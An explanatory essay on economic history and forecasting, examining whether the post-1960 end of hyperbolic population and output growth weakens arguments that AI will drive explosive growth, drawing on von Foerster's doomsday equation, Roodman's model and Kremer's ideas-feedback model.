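# Does the end of hyperbolic growth after 1960 undermine forecasts that AI will accelerate economic growth?

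## What is hyperbolic growth, and why do AI forecasts appeal to it?

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so steeply that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and economic output over thousands of years. Some forecasters take the fit as a reason to expect that artificial intelligence (AI) will make the world economy grow much faster. But the growth rates of population and output stopped rising in the twentieth century. Output has continued to grow since then, while the population growth rate has fallen to about half its peak.

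Researchers usually measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) put GWP at $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so GWP rose and fell with population. Writers on this subject therefore switch freely between population and output.

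GWP rises when there are more people, when poor countries adopt methods that rich ones already use, and when the richest countries find new methods. Economists prefer to separate these causes. To study the last one, they look at a frontier economy, a country at the highest level of technology, which cannot grow by copying others. They usually pick the United States, where output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2% a year since 1870, apart from the Great Depression.

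### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays the same. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At a constant 3%, output doubles about every 23 years, even as the amount added each year keeps rising. After a century, the economy is about 19 times its starting size.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth in which the rate rises with a power of the quantity's size. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. If its first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and so on. However many of these doubling times are added together, the total never exceeds 2,000 years. Infinitely many doublings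 therefore fit into 2,000 years, and the formula gives an infinitely large economy at the end of that period.

| Years elapsed | Size, hyperbolic | Growth rate per year, hyperbolic | Size, exponential with a 1,000-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 0.2% | 2.8 |
| 1,750 | 8 | 0.4% | 3.4 |
| 1,900 | 20 | 1% | 3.7 |
| 1,990 | 200 | 10% | 4.0 |

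The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first thousand years, and nearly all the difference between them comes at the end. In this simplest case of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the formula gives an infinite size. The rate is therefore 1% with a century left and 10% with a decade left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time.

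One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^B. If B is 0, that factor is 1 and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the factor is 2, as in the table. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger.

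Values between 0 and 1 matter most in practice, because Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before. The doubling times shrink more slowly than if they halved, but they still add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, all of them together take about 3,150.

Under this equation, an economy takes 30/B years to go from 3% growth a year to 30%. That is 30 years if B is 1, about 55 if B is 0.55, and 300 if B is 0.1. If B is 0, growth stays at 3%. A forecaster who trusts the curve and thinks B is near the usual estimates will therefore expect growth to rise tenfold within a lifetime.

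Writers use "hyperbolic" in a narrow and a wide sense, which has caused some confusion. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy, which means B = 1. In a comment on the essay, Roodman objected that what matters is whether B is above 0, since any positive value, projected forward, produces infinite output in finite time. The wider meaning is more useful for the argument about AI, because evidence against B = 1 does not rule out other positive values, and growth accelerates under any of them.

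A rising growth rate does not always lead to an infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of something that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth is superexponential forever, but the quantity is finite on every date. The infinity in the equation above comes partly from the choice of a power of y, which is a convenient form rather than a law of nature. A forecaster cannot tell from a few observations of rising growth which kind of curve the economy is on.

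### What an infinity in the formula means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a growth formula that reaches infinity on a given date must fail before then. The best-known case is the population curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The paper allowed an error of five and a half years either way. By that formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

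Mathematicians call a point where a formula goes to infinity a singularity. Physicists are used to seeing singularities in models that work well elsewhere, and they treat one as a sign that the model breaks down before that point and that something it left out takes over. Roodman and Ord both read the growth curves this way, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects growth to become infinite.

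The smooth equation leaves out delay. It treats innovation as infinitely many, infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the globe at once, but real inventions take time to make and adopt. Suppose each feedback cycle, from better technology to more output and back to better technology, takes at least some minimum time, say a month. Then only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite. Growth can still become extremely fast.

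Exponential growth also fails if it continues long enough, but later and less dramatically. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and quite another to say it will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas."

Infinite output is impossible, so the hyperbolic formula must fail at some point, but the forecasts depend on how high growth can rise before it does. That limit also cannot explain why the world economy left the curve when it was growing at only a few per cent a year.

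### Why the pattern appears in AI forecasts

The AI forecasts are mostly about explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every two to three years and becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade. At 3%, it grows by about a third in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes fast growth that only recovers output lost in a disaster.

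Explosive growth and hyperbolic growth are different. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 30% a year and stayed there would be growing explosively, but exponentially rather than hyperbolically, while an economy on a hyperbolic curve can spend thousands of years growing at a small fraction of 1% a year.

The world economy has never grown by 30% in a year, but it has reached unprecedented growth rates before. In the estimates that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Before each of those dates, the next rate would have looked as unprecedented as 30% does today. The second tenfold rise also took much less time than the first, about 500 years against more than 6,000, so anyone who extrapolates the pattern will expect growth to reach 30% within decades. Davidson calls that extrapolation naive but still gives it some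 weight, alongside the steady 2% growth at the frontier.

Forecasters can also appeal to the cause of past hyperbolic growth. On one common explanation, growth sped up because more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, then output could buy more AI systems, and this feedback loop might restart. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say the main lesson of the research on explosive growth is that AI labour is easier to add than human labour. This argument relies on the historical pattern as evidence that such a loop once operated, without extrapolating the curve to predict a date.

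How much the pattern adds to the case that AI will accelerate growth is in doubt. Holden Karnofsky had used it in a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history, but in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit. Economists who start from recent decades reach very different conclusions. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% in total over ten years. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are fundamentally about the history of technology, and much less about the machines. That is probably too strong as a general claim, since much depends on what AI systems can do, but it describes this dispute well.

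### The dispute

Economic growth sped up for millennia, and some forecasters infer that AI can make it speed up again. But the growth rate stopped rising in the twentieth century, so this inference may fail.

How serious a problem the third step is depends partly on whether one measures the record in years or in doublings. The time since 1960 is only about half of 1% of the years since 10,000 BCE, so the pause looks negligible on that measure. It looks much bigger in doublings, because on Roodman's figures GWP has doubled only fifteen or sixteen times in those twelve thousand years, and one of those doublings came between 2000 and 2019. The recent numbers are also far more reliable than the ancient ones, many of which are little more than educated guesses.

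There are four main answers. The first is that whatever drove the acceleration has stopped, so the steady growth of the past century is the only sensible guide to the next. Garfinkel thinks the hyperbolic pattern probably never existed, because although growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. Davidson holds that falling fertility broke the link by which more output led to more people, and that AI could provide a new link. Roodman leaves open the possibility that the break is an ordinary deviation, like earlier slowdowns that ended in a burst of innovation.

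## How well did history fit a hyperbola, and when did it stop?

Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The resulting S-shaped curve, which levels off, describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which people remember for its date, began by suggesting that cooperation might reverse this pattern in a species able to communicate. Its members can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition protects its members better and improves their living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with population.

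### The doomsday equation

Put into symbols, the idea is that the growth rate is proportional to a power of the population, which is the hyperbolic equation with a positive scale exponent B. To test it, the three researchers searched the literature for estimates of world population and kept 24 that did not seem to copy one another, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They then used least squares, a standard method that picks the constants giving the smallest squared gaps between curve and data. The result was:

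N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the date in years. When t reaches 2026.87, the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite population. The margin of error was 5.5 years for that date and 0.009 for the exponent. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so on this fit the growth rate had risen almost exactly in proportion to the population for two thousand years.

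The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7%, which is impressive. But published estimates of past world population can differ by as much as 30%, so the close fit depends partly on which estimates the researchers found. It is also unclear how they did the calculation. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, suggests that they first chose the end date somewhat informally. Once the date is fixed, the rest is easy, because the logarithm of population falls on a straight line against the logarithm of the time remaining.

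Von Foerster and colleagues supported the extrapolation by imagining earlier rulers using the same equation. With the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then left until the date. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the people who chose the equation's form already knew how population had grown in the eleven centuries after Charlemagne.

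Extrapolated backwards, the equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it puts the first human some 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The researchers offered this calculation for fun, and explained that an argument about communication doesn't apply before there is anyone to communicate with. So they accepted that the curve held only while a particular mechanism was at work. They applied this caution less consistently to the future. They wrote that technology had kept pace with population for more than 100 generations, and concluded with considerable confidence that it would do so for at least three more.

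### What happened to world population after 1960

The columns below compare the formula's populations with the United Nations' estimates of the actual population, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
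| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

For thirty years, the real population was larger than the doomsday equation predicted. The two were about equal in 1993 and 1994, and after that the equation's predictions grew much faster than the population. By the middle of 2026, the equation predicted 479 billion people. The actual number was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

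Hyperbolic growth ended before 1990, although the table seems to show it lasting until about then. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes. Under the equation, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7% in 1968. The actual population was therefore growing faster than the equation predicted and building up a lead. The predicted rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and they crossed in the mid-1970s, when the lead was largest. The slower growth then took almost twenty more years to use up the lead. In 1990 the population was still only 4% off the predicted level, even though it was growing by less than 2% a year and the equation predicted 2.7%.

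The same rule can convert each year's growth rate into an implied doomsday date, when population would become infinite. Growth of 2.1% in 1968 implies about 47 years left, or doomsday in 2015, while growth of about 1% in 2019 implies 99 years left, or doomsday in 2118. The implied date would stay fixed under hyperbolic growth and move one year later each year under exponential growth. Between 1968 and 2019 it moved about two years later each year because the growth rate was falling. Anyone tracking growth rates this way would have noticed the break by about 1980, long before it was visible in population totals.

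This delay explains why verdicts published around the doomsday date differ so much on how good the equation was. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993, and Shendruk also says the formula was right until the 1990s. Willms's conference abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, even reports that population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. These claims are all true of the population level. DeGeurin calls the estimate dead wrong, which is true of the level in 2026 and was true of the growth rate decades earlier.

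In October 2026 *Science*, which had published the original paper, published an article on it by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits the paper with an innovation in modelling and some successful prediction before it ultimately failed. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, objects that Birchenall takes the prophecy too seriously. Rocha says it was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The wider lesson, on this account, was that the past is a poor guide to systems that can adapt.

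The text partly supports Rocha. Its last section proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population constant by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but not of the article, which recommends it. Much of the recommended cut has since happened. Women worldwide had about 5 children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures that Roodman cites.

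Even if the date was a joke, the equation fails to explain how populations grow. After 1960, the number of people who could communicate with one another kept rising, and they became better connected. By the paper's reasoning, this should have raised the population growth rate further. Cooperation may still have made people safer and richer, but it no longer made the population grow faster. For the argument about AI, this leaves open whether a larger population kept bringing other benefits, above all higher output.

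### Roodman's model of world output

Output is a better test than population because it can keep accelerating as families shrink, if income per person rises fast enough. Roodman chose gross world product (GWP) for a related reason, judging it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His technical paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the text is from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so it doesn't cover the pandemic or the years of large language models.

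Earlier studies had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated every departure from it as an error. History does not work like that. If a plague kills a third of the population, the next century starts from a lower level, and everything after it comes late. Roodman's model therefore builds the shocks into the growth process itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the familiar hyperbolic one. If δ is negative, the second term is a constant rate of loss, as when knowledge is forgotten or buildings decay. The last term is new and adds randomness. dW is a random nudge, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the nudges. Each run of the equation therefore gives a different history. In one of Roodman's simulations, growth takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it has not taken off by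 5000 CE.

Roodman fitted the model by calculating how probable each observation was, given the one before it, and choosing the constants that made the whole series most probable. He tested this method on simulated histories for which he knew the true value of B. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method that the economist Michael Kremer used on population in 1993. The simulations assume that world history resembles the model's equation, so the gain in precision is real only if it does.

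The preferred estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so it is eleven standard errors from zero, the value for exponential growth. In half of the simulated futures starting from GWP in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. That median has a standard error of 8 years, giving a 95% range from about 2031 to 2063. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only one possibility among several, but the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

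These error ranges cover the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Growth over the past sixty years raises that possibility.

B ranges from 0.43 to 0.63 across four of Roodman's other versions of the estimate, depending on the data used. The highest value comes from extending the series back a million years, with one observation per decade after 1950, which also brings the median date forward to 2041. Using annual observations after 1950 instead moves that date to 2060. In the series that starts in 10,000 BCE, the same switch lowers B from 0.55 to 0.43.

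Roodman prefers the ten-year spacing because annual figures mix short-run booms and recoveries into a model of long-run growth. That is a reasonable concern, but the ten-year spacing also gives less weight to the break, because it includes fewer observations from the years since 1950, when the whole break occurred. Even so, the lowest of the four estimates is ten standard errors above zero, so within this family of models, the evidence for acceleration over twelve thousand years does not depend on how one treats the last seventy years.

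The value of B is less certain than its sign. Kremer estimated 1.22 from population data up to 1960 and 1.03 in another version, close to von Foerster's 1.01. Roodman's method, applied to population, gives about half of Kremer's 1.03. The fertility decline was surprising enough to delay the median date for an infinite population to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

The model fails when applied to income per head. In the typical simulation, income per head becomes infinite before 6600 BCE, both for the world and for France, which Roodman uses to represent the economic frontier. Income per head was nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose very suddenly, and a single hyperbola with random shocks cannot easily produce both. Roodman also gives a theoretical reason, which is that income per head is a ratio, and societies do not reinvest a ratio in itself. The good fit for GWP therefore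 describes the combined growth of population and income per head. That growth came almost entirely from population for most of the period, and mostly from income per head in recent decades.

### How surprising are the decades since 1960?

Roodman's model gives probabilities, so he could measure how far its predictions missed. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier observations and simulated thousands of paths from the last of them. He then recorded the percentile of actual GWP among the simulated values. An observation at the 95th percentile is higher than 95% of the simulations. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

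The percentiles are not spread evenly. GWP was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. If the model were right, the chance of any three given observations all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 are all low, which means that growth was slower than the model predicted from earlier history. When Roodman instead fitted the model to the complete series, including the recent slowdown, the percentiles still fell at every observation from 1960 onwards.

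The two failures are connected because fitting the model to the nineteenth century's burst of growth made it predict faster acceleration after 1960, which explains part of the later shortfall. A critic of the hyperbola can argue that the Industrial Revolution was an exceptional episode and that growth follows no long-run law. A defender can reply that ordinary deviations around a trend would also produce a high stretch followed by a low one. Roodman's test does not settle which is right, though such long runs of high and low values count against his assumption that each shock is independent of the last.

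GWP was close to Roodman's hyperbola in 2019 even though its growth had fallen well below the curve's, as had happened with population in 1990. Critics sometimes mistake this close match for a contradiction in his work. In his less technical account, Roodman extends a smooth hyperbola to 2047 and finds that it reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Working back along that curve gives about $30 trillion for 2000, when actual GWP was about $37 trillion, and $77 trillion for 2019, when it was $74 trillion. In 2019 the curve was growing at about 6.5% a year and the world economy at about 3%.

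If world output behaves as population did, the gap between it and the hyperbola should now grow quickly. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so on a hyperbola with B at 0.55 the next should take about 13 years and finish in 2032. That requires average growth of about 5.5% a year, and the IMF's projections for 2026 and 2027 are well below that. Growth could still accelerate enough to meet that date, but the projections show no sign of it.

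### When did the acceleration stop?

One popular answer is 1960, from Scott Alexander's blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). The essay links the failure of von Foerster's equation to the slowdown in population growth in the 1960s, and it raises the possibility that AI could turn money into researchers, as population growth once turned food into researchers. As the date when hyperbolic growth ended, 1960 is only eight years too early for world population, but it is a poor fit for several other things the argument depends on.

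| What changed | When | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| US population growth | falling since the 1820s | 2.9% a year in the 1820s, 0.7% in the 2010s |
| Births per woman in most of the West | falling from about 1880 | from roughly four or five to about two within a few generations |
| Growth of income per head at the frontier | steady since about 1900 | about 2% a year |
| World population growth | falling since 1968 | 2.1% a year at the peak, about half that now |
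| GWP growth | lower since about 1970 | 4.9% a year in 1950–1973, a little over 3% in 1973–2019 |

The GWP figures in the last row are from Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates underlie Roodman's series. The rows show two breaks, more than half a century apart. In the leading economies, birth rates fell and growth in income per head levelled off around the end of the nineteenth century. In the world as a whole, growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, and then population growth and output growth slowed within a few years of each other.

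World growth could speed up after frontier growth had levelled off because the world total also includes countries behind the frontier. GWP growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per head. Between 1950 and 1973, population grew at almost 2% a year because medicine had cut death rates in poor countries before birth rates fell. Income per head grew at almost 3% a year as western Europe and Japan rebuilt after the war and adopted methods already used in the United States. Both boosts were temporary, since catch-up growth ends once countries reach the frontier and population growth slows once birth rates fall too.

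On this reading, the boom after 1950 hid an earlier break. Income per person in the United States has doubled more than four times since 1870 with no lasting change in its growth rate. If growth at the frontier is what counts, because only that kind can continue indefinitely, then acceleration ended in about 1900 and the hyperbolic curve has been wrong about the leading economies for more than a century.

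One argument for the later date is that new ideas spread across borders, so the relevant population for a feedback from people to ideas may be that of the whole world, or at least of every country that does research. That population grew at an increasing rate until 1968. If so, however, frontier growth should have kept accelerating for most of the twentieth century, and it did not. Either the feedback had weakened before world population growth slowed, or something was offsetting it. Which is right depends on what caused the break, and in particular on whether new ideas had become harder to find.

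The order of events also makes falling fertility a more complicated explanation than accounts that start in 1960 suggest. Fertility did fall first in the West, as a cause should. But fewer births in 1880 mean fewer adult workers only from about 1900, and fewer researchers later still. In the United States, population growth had been declining since the 1820s, even in decades when income growth was speeding up.

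### Was it like earlier slowdowns?

Growth has fallen below trend before. In Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population figures, which Roodman uses, the world's population tripled from 50 million in 1000 BCE to 150 million in 200 BCE. Over the next 1,200 years it grew only to 265 million, as its growth rate fell from about 0.14% a year to 0.05%. Income per head hardly changed during those 1,200 years. Population growth recovered to about 0.15% a year after 1000 CE, and the population reached 360 million by 1200. In 1400, after the Black Death, it was 350 million.

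Both slowdowns ended with growth at least as fast as before. Population grew by 0.19% a year in the fifteenth century and 0.25% in the sixteenth, faster than in any earlier period in the series. An observer in 1400 who concluded that acceleration had ended would have had two centuries of good evidence, but would have been wrong within a few generations.

Here too, the comparison with the present break depends on whether one counts years or doublings.

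| Period | Years | Change in world output | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 | up by about three-quarters | 0.8 |
| 1200–1400 | 200 | down by about 5% | none |
| 1960–2019 | 59 | almost nine times as large | 3.1 |

The present break is by far the shortest in years, but measured in doublings it is nearly four times as long as the slowdown after 200 BCE, and the slowdown after 1200 does not register. Counting from 1970 instead of 1960 lowers the present break to 2.4 doublings, which changes the comparison little.

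Roodman's equation is a reason to count time in doublings of the economy rather than in years, although he does not draw this conclusion himself. Leaving aside the small term for decay, the average growth rate and the variance of the shocks to growth both rise with Y^B, so a larger economy grows faster and also goes through random shocks faster. Sixty years in the modern economy therefore contain far more independent shocks than sixty years in the Middle Ages, and bad luck is more likely to average out. An unlucky stretch of less than one doubling is unremarkable in such a model, but three doublings without acceleration are much harder to attribute to chance.

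But the model is weakest on this point, because it assumes that shocks are independent, while historical shocks come in long runs. Some causes of slow growth also take the same time to pass however large the economy is. A fall in fertility plays out over generations of 25 or 30 years, however fast output grows, and two generations is a short time for a demographic change to finish. The present break also differs from the earlier two. Output barely grew in the first and shrank in the second, whereas since 1960 it has grown faster than in any century before the twentieth. There has been no collapse to recover from, so the usual reason for expecting a rebound, that plague passes and order returns, does not apply. Growth would need a new cause to accelerate again, or the repair of whatever link had failed.

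## Why would growth speed up with population, and how did falling fertility stop it?

The most developed explanation of the long acceleration is a cycle that Davidson calls the ideas feedback loop. New ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. On this account, growth kept speeding up until richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people.

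### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

The loop can speed up because, unlike other inputs to production, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Every farmer in the world can use the same plough design simultaneously, whereas only one can use a particular plough. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival. Following Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, Kremer (1993) points out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that a technology costs the same to invent however many people use it.

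If a country doubles its farmers, ploughs and land, it can run a second copy of every farm and harvest twice as much. The new farms can use the existing designs without anyone having to reinvent them. If the designs also improve enough to double each farm's yield, the harvest is four times as large. Doubling all the inputs, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output.

But nobody can double the land, so each extra worker on the same fields adds less to the harvest than the last. Growth speeds up only if the gain from ideas outweighs this crowding.

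### The loop in three equations

Kremer's model starts with output:

Y = A·L^(1−θ)

Y is output and L is the number of people. A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, which economists use as a measure of technology. θ is the fixed-factor share, the weight in production of inputs that nobody can increase, here land. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of θ for farming societies, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land. If θ is one-third, doubling the population on the same land raises output by 59%, so income per person falls by about 21%.

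The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above subsistence, the population grows until crowding brings income back down. Income per person is A·L^(−θ), and if it always returns to the same level, then:

L is proportional to A^(1/θ)

With θ at one-third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, each as poor as before. The historical record fits this fairly well. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997, published in 2000) cites estimates that English real wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300. In Ireland, the potato let the population grow enormously in the century before the Great Famine without making people better off.

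The last equation describes research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

This is how much technology improves each year, leaving out a constant that only sets the pace. In the equation, research effort is a fixed share of what the population does. λ, the research scale, is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas from a 1% rise in research effort. It is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, less than 1 if they often duplicate one another's work, and more than 1 if contact with others makes each person more inventive. β, the research difficulty, measures how fast further gains get harder as technology advances. With a constant population, technology improves by the same percentage every year if β is 0, and by the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage, if β is 1.

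Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ/A^β. Since L is proportional to A^(1/θ), this rate is proportional to:

A^(λ/θ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ/θ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β is greater than θ. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, but it also feeds more people who can look for it. Growth speeds up if the extra people more than make up for the extra difficulty. Suppose θ is one-third and both λ and β are 1. Doubling technology then multiplies the population by eight and the difficulty by two, so technology grows four times as fast. With the same θ and λ, β would have to reach 3 before acceleration stopped. The condition is easy to meet in a farming society because a small improvement in technology supports many more people.

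In the same equations, population grows at a rate proportional to L^(λ − βθ), so the scale exponent B is λ − βθ. If λ is 1 and β is 0, B is 1 and population follows von Foerster's curve almost exactly. In the example above, B is two-thirds.

Crowding might also make people too poor or too busy to invent, and the weak research record of some poor, populous countries could support this. Kremer calculates that a sudden rise in population would reduce total research only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. This effect hardly matters over thousands of years, because in the model population rises only after technology has improved, and income stays the same.

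### What the population record can show

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. If population had no effect on invention, population growth should not depend on population size. Instead, growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the simplest version of the model predicts. Three other compilations of population estimates also showed growth rising with size. The growth rate also rose before the modern period. It averaged below 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% over the next ten thousand years, and 0.073% between the year 1 and 1600.

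This is good evidence that growth accelerated, but weaker evidence of why. If a population's growth speeds up for any reason, its growth rate and its size will rise together. Kremer found that an exponential function of the date, with a suitably chosen constant, could replace population in the regression. He rejected this alternative because few economic quantities had grown exponentially over such a long period.

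A population curve also cannot determine λ and β separately, since many pairs of values give the same B. With θ at one-third, B is 1 even if λ is 0 and β is −3. In that case people contribute nothing, and each idea makes the next one much easier to find. Kremer ruled this out with modern data. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, which under this alternative should have made it grow eight times as fast, but no such increase occurred.

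### Five regions that could not share ideas

Kremer found more direct evidence in geography. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the continents. This nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. No population counts exist from that time, so Kremer used land area as a proxy.

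| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | iron, printing, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | hunting and gathering, with neither |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none, as the inhabitants had died out |

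The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools, a technology the Tasmanians later lost.

The model predicts the order of the regions by population density much better than it predicts the densities themselves. To reach the Old World's actual density by 1500, it needs an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one in the world population series. Even then, it predicts only about a sixth of the density that Kremer's source gives for the Americas. Kremer suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the world's population in 10,000 BCE.

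In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued for a well-known rival explanation, that Eurasia pulled ahead because it had most of the wild plants and animals worth domesticating. By his count, 13 of the 14 large mammals domesticated before the twentieth century came from Eurasia, one from South America and none from Australia. Eurasians could therefore have started farming earlier and built up dense populations even if having more people did not speed up invention. A large landmass is likely to have both more people and more useful species, so a ranking by area cannot separate the two explanations.

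Domestication does not explain why Tasmania fell behind mainland Australia, though, because neither had farms. Diamond attributed Tasmania's position to its small population, in an article that Kremer cites. So the population effect looks most secure among a few thousand isolated people, who may lose a skill when the last person who knows it dies. The AI argument depends on what happens in much larger populations. The comparison of Eurasia with the Americas is weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of people invent faster than tens of millions, because domestication could also explain Eurasia's lead.

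### How the models make fertility fall

If income always stays at subsistence level, the three equations lead to infinite population on a finite date. This is partly because they let population respond to new technology immediately and without limit, whereas people can multiply by only a few per cent a year. Kremer's fuller version accounts for this limit by making population growth depend on income, rising with income among the poor and falling with income among the rich.

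While technology improves slowly, population nearly keeps pace and income barely changes. As technology speeds up, population lags further behind and income rises slowly. Eventually technology advances faster than population can follow even at its maximum growth rate. Income then rises past the level at which population growth peaks, and population growth slows because richer people have fewer children. This is the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. On this account, the feedback loop between population and technology ended because of its own acceleration, without needing an outside shock. But Kremer assumes that richer people have fewer children, based on earlier theories and surveys, rather than deriving it.

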